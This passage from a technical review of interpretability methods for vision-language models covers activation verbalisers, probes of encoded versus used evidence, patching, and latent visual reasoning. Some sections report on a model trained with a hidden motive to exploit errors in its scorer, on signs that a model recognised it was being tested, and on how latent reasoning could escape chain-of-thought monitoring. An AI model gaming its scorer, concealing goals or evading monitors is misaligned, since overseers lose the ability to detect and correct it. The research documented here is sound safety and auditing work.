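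Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, Flow-NLA, because rebuilding one vector fails to reward some useful information. Suppose $h$ is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and the explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero. For any guess $u$ of length 1, the expected squared distance is

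$$2 - 2\,u \cdot (\text{average of the remaining vectors}) = 2$$

which is the same as without the explanation. The verbaliser gets no credit for it.

In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of $h$ with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is $(0.6, 0.6)$, it is equally close to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and knowing that $h$ is horizontal settles the choice. Averaging over many noise levels rewards explanations for narrowing down the possible vectors. This lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims in all three models:

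| Model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations were about as useful as before on average, but predictions of whether Apertus would answer or refuse a request became less accurate. Most claims still lacked support. The red-green swap is also a problem for Flow-NLA, because its reconstructor could swap the colours back before removing the noise.

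### What an oracle can learn to leave out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it less accurate. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same secret.

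Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the problem lay in how these oracles turned the information into an answer. This may be because the secret was present in all their training vectors, so it never helped them tell one answer from another. The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse to answer questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle. An auditor therefore cannot treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that it is absent.

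Comparing a model with its original version may make the effect of extra training easier to read, because subtracting one model's vectors from the other's removes what the two have in common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to the difference between the vectors of a model trained to hide a secret word and those of its original version. The explanations revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

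### What the tools have uncovered

The best argument for verbalisers is that they suggest explanations investigators would not have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the message contained an obvious cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this independently of the NLA by finding training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

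Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. This hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders mostly revealed individual habits instead of the motive. NLAs trained at a later layer did not reveal the motive.

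Other findings are harder to confirm. On 26% of the problems in a popular coding set, NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also fell, as expected, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the model represented the prompts as artificial-looking without believing it was being tested.

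The amount of text NLAs must generate limits how widely they can be used. Explaining each vector takes about 500 tokens, so describing all 256 visual tokens of one photograph would take around 128,000.

### What a picture can settle

If a verbaliser describes a visual token as part of a red apple, anyone can compare the description with the photograph. That comparison would soon reveal a verbaliser that swapped red and green. We have no similar record of a model's hidden intentions. Denamganaï could check whether a hint had caused an answer only by rerunning the model without the hint, and no equally simple rerun shows what a model is planning.

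Denamganaï's analysis of transcripts also applies to pictures. If $Y$ is a fact that the picture settles, such as the colour of the apple, the amount of information $I$ about it cannot increase along the way:

$$I(Y; z) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; \text{picture})$$

Looking at the picture is therefore the better way to learn the apple's colour, but the explanation is useful for finding out whether the model has represented that colour.

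Comparing the explanation with the picture only partly tests whether the explanation matches the vector. Suppose the photograph shows a red traffic light and the explanation calls it green. The verbaliser may have introduced the error, or the model may have represented the light as green and the verbaliser described that correctly. A correct description can also come from the verbaliser's general knowledge, since it can call a banana yellow even if the vector doesn't contain the colour.

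Pairs of pictures that differ in one detail are more informative. If explanations reliably change from "yellow" to "blue" when only the banana's colour changes, the vectors must carry that information, since the verbaliser receives nothing else from the picture. Lek and colleagues ran a similar test with closely related texts and found that explanations distinguished the texts better as training progressed, even as confabulation increased. A test on colours would not check claims about the model's intentions.

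## Telling encoded information from used information

A vision-language model can answer a question wrongly even though its visual tokens contain the right answer. Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and the model says it is green. The visual tokens may not have encoded the colour red, or the language model may have failed to use it properly. The answer is the same in both cases. A better vision encoder might help if the colour is missing from the tokens, but would do little if it is already there.

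In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues name the two kinds of error. A visual-representation failure occurs when the model's internal vectors lack the evidence for the right answer, while a visual-utilization failure occurs when the vectors contain that evidence but the model still answers incorrectly. The researchers built a probe called VELens to estimate how common each kind is.

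### From word ranks to a verdict

VELens handles questions about one property of one object, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", with a fixed list of possible answers. The photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection in which people have marked objects and listed their properties. The researchers therefore know where the object is and what the right answer is. The probe works in four steps:

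1. At every layer, apply the logit lens to each visual token inside the object's region, which ranks the whole vocabulary from best to worst match.
2. For each token, compute the share of rival answers that rank below the right answer.
3. Average these shares over the object's tokens, which gives one score per layer.
4. Feed the layer scores into a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability that the evidence is present.

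Suppose the right answer is "red", one of 11 candidate colours, and it ranks 40th in the vocabulary at one token. If "green" ranks 12th and the nine other colours rank below 40th, the token's score is 9/10. Commas and words like "the" can rank above all the colours without affecting the score, because VELens compares the right answer only with the other candidates.

The regression learns from the human labels, using scores for properties the object has as positive examples and scores for properties it lacks as negative ones. A separate probe checks whether the model has located the object. The most accurate version measures how strongly the question's word for the object attends to the object's region compared with the rest of the picture. Evidence counts as present only if both probes find it. Together, the probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

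### Bounding the share of unused evidence

Even a good probe makes mistakes, so the share of the model's errors in which the probe finds evidence may differ from the share in which evidence exists. Veikherman and colleagues proved bounds on the true share, $\mu$, that can be calculated from the probe's results on two edited copies of each image, one with the object made to stand out and one with it made harder to see.

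Among the questions that the model got wrong, let $d$ be the share in which the probe finds evidence in the original image, and $d_+$ the share in which it finds evidence after the object has been emphasized. Let $m_-$ be the share in which it finds no evidence after the object has been degraded. Then

$$1 - \frac{1-d}{m_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{d}{d_+}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the probe finds evidence in 70% of errors, finds it in 90% after the object is highlighted, and finds none in 80% after the object is blurred. The lower bound is $1 - 0.30/0.80 = 62.5\%$ and the upper bound is $0.70/0.90 = 77.8\%$.

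The theorem needs an assumption that the researchers call probe dominance. When the evidence really is encoded, the probe must find it at a rate of at least $d_+$. When the evidence really is missing, the probe must report nothing at a rate of at least $m_-$. The lower bound follows quickly. A share $1-\mu$ of the errors lacks the evidence, and the probe reports nothing in at least $m_-$ of those, so

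$$1 - d \ge m_-(1-\mu),$$

which rearranges to the left side of the theorem. The same reasoning about detections gives $d \ge d_+\,\mu$ and the right side.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because that would require knowing in which errors the model had encoded the evidence. It could plausibly fail, because a visual token that encodes "banana" might give "yellow" a high rank by association, even if it carries no information about colour. Noise over the banana hides the fruit as well as its colour, so this false detection would occur in the original image but not the degraded one. In that case $m_-$ would be too high, and the true share could lie below the lower bound.

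### How often the evidence was there

In the experiment itself, the researchers emphasized each object by blurring its surroundings and degraded it by mixing in 30% random noise. VELens found the evidence in most errors:

| Model | Errors with evidence found | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The upper bounds are less informative, because blurring the surroundings raised detection in LLaVA by only about two percentage points. However, the probe did respond to the picture, since it detected evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors with 90% noise on the object.

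The result for LLaVA is less sensitive to the assumption than the result for Qwen. If the probe catches all encoded evidence but also reports evidence in half of the cases where there is none, the 15.6% of LLaVA errors without a detection would be half of the true representation failures. Representation failures would then make up 31.2% of LLaVA's errors, and utilization failures the other 68.8%. The same calculation for Qwen puts utilization failures at only 40%.

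Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis predicts which errors can be fixed. They raised the attention scores between the words of the question and the object's visual tokens at every layer, which multiplied the weight of those tokens by about 7.4 before the usual rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports the diagnosis. However, three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so weak attention to the object is probably only part of the problem. The method also needs someone to mark the object first.

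These figures cover two fairly small models and questions about colour, material and shape. The researchers ignored fine distinctions, counting "navy blue" as "blue", and excluded photographs with several objects of the same type but different properties. Counting objects or comparing their positions requires evidence from several regions, which VELens does not yet combine.

*Read Before You Use* (2026) ran a behavioural test of a related task, in which models answered questions from a stored memory of images and text. Separate questions checked whether the models could read the relevant evidence. They failed to read it in about 21% of cases. In another 29% to 32%, they read it correctly but got the original question wrong. Failures of use were therefore more common than failures of reading, as in VELens's estimates, but by a smaller margin.

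A third cause of error is that the model sees an object clearly but knows nothing about it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) trained probes in four models to separate these errors from failures of visual evidence. Probes on visual tokens at layer 8 scored 95.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 60.5 and 64.9 for two kinds of probe on other hidden states at that layer. Errors on questions that need outside knowledge therefore need a check for missing knowledge before anyone attributes them to the model's use of the image.

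### Copying states between runs

VELens can show that evidence was present when a model answered incorrectly, but not which internal states the model relies on when it answers correctly. Activation patching tests this by copying states from one run of a model into another. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used it to trace how image information reaches the answer in Qwen3-VL-4B, and found similar patterns in other models.

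They paired images that have different answers to the same question. For example, a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate can be paired with its mirror image. The researchers saved the residual stream from the mirror-image run and inserted part of it into the run on the original photograph. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the inserted states contain information that the later layers can act on. The restoration score measures the size of the change:

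$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{mirror}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of "right" in one of the runs. If the probability is 0.02 for the original photograph, 0.92 for the mirror image and 0.74 after patching, the score is $0.72/0.90 = 0.8$.

The results depended on the task. When the model was asked to identify an object, patching the visual tokens changed the answer, but patching the words of the question had no effect at any layer. Information about the object's identity apparently passed directly from the visual tokens to the final position, where the model produces its answer.

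For questions about how two objects are arranged, patching the visual tokens worked in the early layers. In the middle layers, the information moved to the positions of the question's words, and from then on patching the visual tokens made no difference. For questions about where a single object is in the picture, the information took this indirect route with photographs and the direct route with simple drawn shapes.

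Salazar and colleagues then replaced the image with random noise and inserted, at every layer, the question's states from a run on the real image. The model chose the right answer from a list of candidates in 81.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the type of image. This worked even for recognizing objects, where the question's states had made no difference when a real image was present. Those states therefore carry enough visual information to answer the question, although the model normally gets the answer from elsewhere.

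One of these results looked better than it was because of the list of candidate answers. The patched model scored 100% when asked where a drawn shape was, but the researchers compared only the probabilities of "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". The model's most probable word overall was "center" in 399 of 400 cases.

### When a model has more than one route

A second route can hide the effect of blocking the first, as in Abhinandan and colleagues' blocking experiments. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the visual tokens, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. It did not fall at all on object recognition, even though patching had shown that the model uses this route for that task.

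Blocking tests whether a model can work without a route. Patching between two ordinary images gives better evidence about which route it normally uses. The noise experiment tests whether the alternative route would be enough by itself. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether visual information reaches the answer directly or through the question, perhaps partly because they used different tests.

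The route can also change with the prompt format. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the model rely more on the question's positions when recognizing objects, although its accuracy hardly changed. Paraphrasing the question without changing the task did not switch the route. A result from one prompt format may therefore not apply to another.

### Using the language model as its own probe

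Patching can show that a group of visual tokens affects an answer without showing which directions in them matter. An ordinary probe finds directions, but the model may ignore them. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) derives the directions from the language model itself, which the paper calls the decoder. Its method, DaP, measures how the answer to a fixed question would change if the visual tokens changed slightly.

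The idea is the same as approximating a curve by a straight line. Near $x = 3$, the curve $x^2$ has slope 6, so $3.1^2$ is approximately $9 + 6 \times 0.1 = 9.6$, close to the true value of 9.61. For a language model, the slope is a matrix. For a question $q$, the matrix $J_q$ describes how a vector near the end of the language model responds to small changes in the object's average visual token. DaP averages this matrix over a few sample images and gives each possible answer $t$ the score

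$$z_t = w_t^\top J_q\,(\hat v - \hat v_0)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the average of the object's visual tokens, $\hat v_0$ is the average of $\hat v$ over the sample images, and $w_t$ is the output embedding of the answer. The product $J_q^\top w_t$ is the direction in the visual tokens that most raises the score of answer $t$.

Suppose $\hat v - \hat v_0 = (2, 1)$ for a taxi, and a question about colour gives the directions $(1, 3)$ for "yellow" and $(2, -1)$ for "grey". The scores are $2 + 3 = 5$ and $4 - 1 = 3$, so DaP answers "yellow". A question about material gives different directions, so DaP can answer "metal" from the same tokens.

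A full straight-line approximation would also include a constant term. De Senneville and colleagues left it out of the score because it outweighed the information from the image, making "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red" whatever the object looked like. When DaP chooses from the whole vocabulary, it first uses the constant term to find the 200 words most likely to answer, for example, a question about colour, and then picks from those.

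The researchers compared DaP with an ordinary trained probe on Qwen3-VL-4B, fitting both to 16 images for each of four common answers. They also edited the visual tokens along each method's directions and checked whether the model then gave a chosen wrong answer. All figures are percentages:

| Question about | Probe accuracy | DaP accuracy | Full model accuracy | Successful edits, probe | Successful edits, DaP |
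|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 26.0 | 83.5 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 22.5 | 82.2 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 23.3 | 86.3 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 15.4 | 80.3 |
| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 9.7 | 43.8 |

The last row separates encoded information from used information most clearly. The trained probe identified objects more accurately than the full model did, so it was reading real information. But edits along its directions changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, while DaP was less accurate and its edits worked more than four times as often. The probe's directions indicate what an object is but have little influence on the model's answer, at least at the edit strength used here. Stronger edits made the probe more effective, so the difference depends partly on edit strength.

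Directions fitted with a question in English still changed the reported colour 83.0% of the time when the researchers asked in Chinese, so the success on colour does not depend on one English word. In an example with an indirect question, they edited a yellow taxi towards pink and asked what was unusual about the picture, and the answer reflected the new colour. Edits towards colours other than the four fitted ones worked only 25.2% of the time.

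A linear approximation misses much of what the language model does. When DaP could pick any word on its list, its top word matched the model's answer only 28% to 38% of the time. In judging whether a person was laughing, the full model was 95.1% accurate and DaP was 65.9% accurate. The face covers only a few visual tokens, and averaging over the whole person probably dilutes them. When asked to name orange-coloured objects that were not oranges, DaP answered "orange" for 20% of them, compared with 4% for the full model.

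### Right answers from unnatural states

An edit can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that real inputs never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network in which this happens. It sorts lists of four numbers into classes A and B, and it answers A if any of its three units is active. One of the units computes

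$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The real A inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the real B inputs are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. This unit outputs zero for all four. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, which is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. The first B input then becomes $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$, and the unit outputs $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$. The network's answer changes to A, but only because of a unit that no real A input activates. The same edit also changes the answer to A for the other B input, but through a unit that real A inputs do activate, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the network's answers alone.

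Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the problem in text-only language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test sentence, then used a standard method that searches for the most effective direction to edit. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", for three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the planted pathways. Checking how close an edited state was to its nearest natural neighbours did not expose these edits, which on this task tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine edits did.

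The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed signs of relying on unusual activity. But Liu and Chen found that the check for unusual activity caught at most 2.6% of successes that used the wrong mechanism when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, so it could easily have missed subtle cases. A search that had to avoid the main directions of variation produced suspicious results in about 30% of its successes on one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B.

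DaP should be less prone to this problem than a search for the most effective edit, because it measures slopes at real images, where silent units contribute little or nothing. But its edits are large. At the strength used in the table, the added vector is as long as the object's average visual token, while the edit that turned dogs into cats in GLM-5.2 was a fifth as long as the vectors it changed. Large edits are more likely to push a model into states that no photograph would produce. Patching can also do this when it combines the question's states from one image with the visual tokens of another.

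### Side effects

An edit meant to change one property may also change others. To measure this, de Senneville and colleagues set each method to a strength at which 40% of its edits succeeded, then checked whether unrelated properties had changed. In their broadest test, covering 570 properties, DaP's edits changed the object's name 4.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the trained probe. DaP's success rates of over 80% came from stronger edits, which probably cause side effects more often.

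An edit can also leave the model with contradictory evidence. In one example, researchers edited a moving taxi so that the model would treat it as parked, but left the motion blur in place. The model's description was fluent but gave an invented alternative cause for the blur. This result gives little indication of how the model would handle a real photograph of a parked taxi. The ant that became an iPod with a reddish-brown surface is a similar case.

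Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of their small network, Grant and colleagues found that the same edit could produce the intended class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, even though the network would not have produced C in either context without the edit. Researchers can test an edit on more questions and images, but they cannot test every context.

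## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. In latent visual reasoning, some VLMs replace part of this text with latent reasoning tokens, which are vectors that the model generates and then takes back in as input. This is appealing because angles, positions and shapes are hard to put into words, but nobody can read the vectors directly.

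### Feeding a vector back

Suppose a user asks which way a small arrow in the corner of a photograph points. A model that reasons in text might first write "The arrow is at the bottom left, next to the sign". After each word, its next input is the embedding of the token it has just picked using its last-layer vector $h_t$. In latent mode, the model skips the vocabulary:

$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} E(\text{token chosen from } h_t) & \text{in text mode} \\ \phi(h_t) & \text{in latent mode} \end{cases}$$

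Here $E$ looks up an embedding. The function $\phi$ is an optional small network, and some models simply use $h_t$ unchanged. A typical run has three steps:

1. The model produces a special start marker, in the same way as it would produce a word.
2. It feeds its last-layer vector back as the next input for a fixed number of steps, for example 6 to 12.
3. The software inserts an end marker, and the model goes back to writing text. It can now attend to the new vectors as well as to the image and the earlier words.

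A vector can in principle carry far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most $\log_2 150{,}000$, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers could convey 4,096 bits even if each number held only one usable bit. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes a general version of this argument, but warns that noise and accidental correlations may fill the extra capacity.

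### Training the vectors

Most developers give the model targets for its vectors. Each training example comes with a helper image, such as an enlarged crop of the arrow. A vision encoder turns the helper image into features, which the software averages down to $K$ target vectors $z^*_1, \dots, z^*_K$. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, write the usual loss as

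$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, x) \;+\; \gamma\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k)$$

The first part scores the text tokens $y_t$, given the image and question $x$, the earlier text $y_{<t}$ and the vectors $z$. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how far the model's own vectors $\hat z_k$ are from the targets, using squared distance or cosine similarity. Many methods use the targets as $z$ during training, so the model learns to answer from them, but the finished model has only the vectors it generates itself. A second stage of training usually drops the targets and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

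Neither part of the loss requires the answer to depend on the vectors. The first part can be just as low if the model answers from the original image, and the second only makes the vectors resemble the helper image's features.

The main methods differ in where the targets come from:

| Method | Source of the targets | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Features of a helper image, compressed into a few vectors | Trained for particular tasks, such as planning a route around obstacles |
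| LVR | Features of the relevant region, taken from an encoding of the whole image | The targets keep some context from the rest of the picture |
| LanteRn | Features of a helper image, encoded separately | The helper image need not be part of the original |
| ILVR | A slowly updated copy of the model, which receives the helper image | Generates several blocks of vectors, with text in between |
| Monet | Internal vectors of a teacher model that receives the helper image | Trains on the model's own vectors instead of feeding in the targets |

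Mirage is the system from *Machine Mental Imagery*. The helper images in the training data for LVR, LanteRn and Monet are mostly crops of the original picture.

### What readers lose

Written reasoning gives people a way to catch a model's misbehaviour before it does harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues for monitoring it. The paper notes that models that exploit flaws in a test or sabotage a task often reveal this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag such text for review or block the action that follows.

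They argue that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, although a future model might lose this habit. They also argue that models have no choice on hard enough tasks. Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down to an earlier layer. A result from the top layer can re-enter the bottom layer only as a generated token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which people can normally understand.

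Latent reasoning removes this constraint, because the vector carries the result from the top layer back to the bottom. A model could then reason through many steps in a row without writing a word. Korbak and colleagues list such designs among the threats to monitoring, and suggest that developers consider the loss of readable reasoning when they choose an architecture. They also acknowledge that written reasoning is incomplete, that harmless-looking text can accompany harmful reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

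One counter-argument is that latent reasoning could eventually make models easier to read. Training that rewards only correct answers may turn written reasoning into a private shorthand anyway, and a monitor would then have to piece together meanings spread across many tokens. If each latent vector held one complete thought, an activation verbaliser could translate each vector separately. However, one vector may hold several thoughts at once, and verbalisers' output often includes false details. The argument also assumes that the vectors contain the model's reasoning, an assumption that several groups tested in 2026.

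### Replacing the vectors

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated reasoning in vectors as a chain from the input to the vectors to the answer, and tested each link separately.

To test the first link, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and Mirage on route-planning puzzles. Vectors at the same step were very similar across different images and questions, and grew more similar with each step. LVR's vectors were nearly identical by the second step and Monet's by about the fifth. The internal vectors for written words stayed much more varied.

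Very similar vectors can still carry usable information. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet a later layer could tell them apart by their second number. Li and colleagues therefore also wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about image regions that Monet had already processed, and had it answer them using only the vectors it had produced. It did worse than models that guessed from the question alone, while accuracy with the original image reached 76.7%. This is evidence that the vectors held little usable detail, although Monet's training had not prepared it to answer without an image.

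To test the second link, they replaced all of Monet's vectors with one fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on V\*, which tests whether models can find small details in large photographs, and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two similar benchmarks. Replacing Mirage's vectors with random noise with the same average and spread also made little difference.

Viveiros and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet. They replaced the vectors with zeros, noise, or features from a region of an unrelated photograph. In a fourth condition, they ended latent mode as soon as it began, so the model generated no vectors. For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within 2 points of normal.

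If even one replacement leaves accuracy unchanged, the model can reach that accuracy without the original vectors. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the replacement may have put the model into a state it has never been in. For example, one version of Monet fell from 76% to 41% accuracy when its vectors were set to zero, but scored 78% when it skipped them.

Perhaps the models would have used better vectors if they had been able to produce them. To test this, the researchers turned to VisCoT, a dataset that includes helper images, and gave each model the ideal vectors computed from those images. The table shows accuracy in percent:

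| Vectors supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Ideal | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |
| From an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |

Even the ideal vectors gave at most a small improvement, and LVR did slightly better with no vectors at all. Viveiros and colleagues call this latent bypass. Individual answers may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages, but the averages make it unlikely that the vectors are the source of these models' accuracy.

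### Why the vectors go unused

If a helper image is a crop of the original photograph, the model already receives everything in it as part of the photograph. The vectors then add nothing that would help the model predict the answer, so training does little to make it depend on them.

Viveiros and colleagues checked this explanation by retraining LanteRn. A version trained with meaningless placeholder tokens in place of the vectors scored 79% on new questions, the same as a version that received ideal vectors. The researchers then hid the relevant region of the main image during training and testing, so that only the vectors contained it. Accuracy was 75% with ideal vectors, 61% with vectors from an unrelated image, and 59% for a version trained with placeholders. The same kind of model therefore uses the vectors when they contain information it can't get elsewhere.

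Hiding part of the picture is artificial, so the researchers also built a task in which an intermediate image would be useful. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy of it. The model has to apply the same rotation to a second shape and choose the result from four options. The helper image demonstrates the rotation. They trained LanteRn on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested it on 400 others:

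| Vectors supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From another puzzle's helper image | 30% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| None (a version trained with placeholders) | 34% |

Guessing would give 25%. The model clearly learned to use a good intermediate step, but its own vectors helped no more than placeholders did. With 400 puzzles, the differences between 30%, 33% and 34% could be due to chance.

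The models' generated vectors were also poor copies of their targets. For each of 300 VisCoT examples, Viveiros and colleagues ranked all 300 targets by their similarity to the generated vectors. The right target came first in 0.3% to 3.3% of cases, compared with 0.3% by chance. The generated vectors for different examples had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.98. The targets were mostly far more varied, with an average similarity of 0.22 for LVR, for instance, but Monet's targets were nearly identical.

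Part of this collapse seems to come from errors that build up as each vector feeds into the next. The loss may also encourage it, because a model that can't predict the right vector gets a lower loss by outputting an average of the possible ones. Suppose the target is equally likely to be $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ and the model can't tell which. If it picks one of them, the squared distance is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. If it outputs the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, the squared distance is always 0.5.

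### Markers without contents

These results leave open whether better-trained vectors would store visual information. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model called MVH to test that idea under favourable conditions. Its 20 target vectors are an average of the whole helper image, averages for the nine cells of a three-by-three grid, and ten vectors for patches relevant to the question. MVH's vectors varied more between examples, with an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet. MVH also had the highest average accuracy of the three on four benchmarks, at 69.7%. The best version of Monet scored 67.6%, and the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 63.5%.

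The researchers ran four tests on MVH, ILVR and Monet, using two training stages of each:

| Test | Expected result if the vectors store visual information | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vectors with zeros, random values or a fixed vector | Accuracy falls | Average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points |
| Blank out the image and insert vectors the model produced when it had the image | Much of the lost accuracy returns | MVH rose from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the image |
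| Insert the vectors from a different example | The model often gives that example's answer | It did so in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the chance rate of 25% |
| Keep the start and end markers but remove the vectors | Questions that the model solved only with latent reasoning become unsolved | In most versions of MVH and ILVR, 78% to 100% stayed solved |

The first test shows only that the answer doesn't need the vectors while the image is available. The second test removed the image, and the vectors recovered only $4.8/61.7$, or 7.8%, of the lost accuracy, though this estimate is rough because the test had few usable examples. The third test used vectors from real runs, which avoids the unnatural states that zeros and noise may cause. It failed even when both examples used the same photograph with different questions. Some information may still be readable only in the run that produced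 it.

In the fourth test, the percentages refer to questions that the model answered correctly with latent reasoning and incorrectly without it. They leave out questions that the model got wrong only when it used latent reasoning, so they don't measure the overall gain in accuracy. Some versions also had very few questions that latent reasoning corrected, and the version of Monet trained with reinforcement learning was an exception to the pattern. For most versions of MVH and ILVR, though, the benefit on the corrected questions did not require the contents of the vectors or the extra steps spent generating them.

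The markers act partly as switches. When Guo and colleagues set the markers' embeddings to zero, accuracy fell by 58.5 points for first-stage MVH and 65.1 points for first-stage ILVR. On V\*, these models repeatedly entered latent mode without finishing. The drop therefore reflects a failure to switch modes properly, not a loss of facts about the picture stored in the markers. Monet and second-stage ILVR lost at most 2 points.

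It is less clear how the markers help on the questions that stayed solved. In MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was more concentrated in latent mode than while the model wrote its answer, which might help the model find small details. But transferring this attention pattern directly did not reliably work better than equally concentrated attention on random places.

### Writing the visual steps down

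Li and colleagues also trained a model, CapImagine, to describe the visual steps in words. They started from Monet's training data and asked a small VLM to caption each crop, or to state what a marked-up copy of the image revealed. They then removed flawed examples, which left 17,000 of the original 125,000. CapImagine and Monet both build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All scores are percentages:

| Model | V\* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
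|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Monet, trained on the same 17,000 examples | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 |
| CapImagine, with a placeholder instead of each description | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 |

CapImagine beat Monet on all three benchmarks and took about as long to produce its answers, so readable steps did not make the model less accurate or much slower here. The descriptions explain only part of the lead. In the last row, one meaningless token replaces each description, and the model still did better than Monet trained on the same examples. The descriptions added 3.2 points on V\* and nothing on HRBench-4K.

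CapImagine's answers do depend on what it writes. When another model rewrote its descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. The noise tests on latent vectors aren't a fair comparison, though, because noise doesn't point to any particular answer. A closer comparison would replace the descriptions with irrelevant text or, as Guo and colleagues did, replace the vectors with ones from a run that led to a different answer.

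### Models whose vectors may matter more

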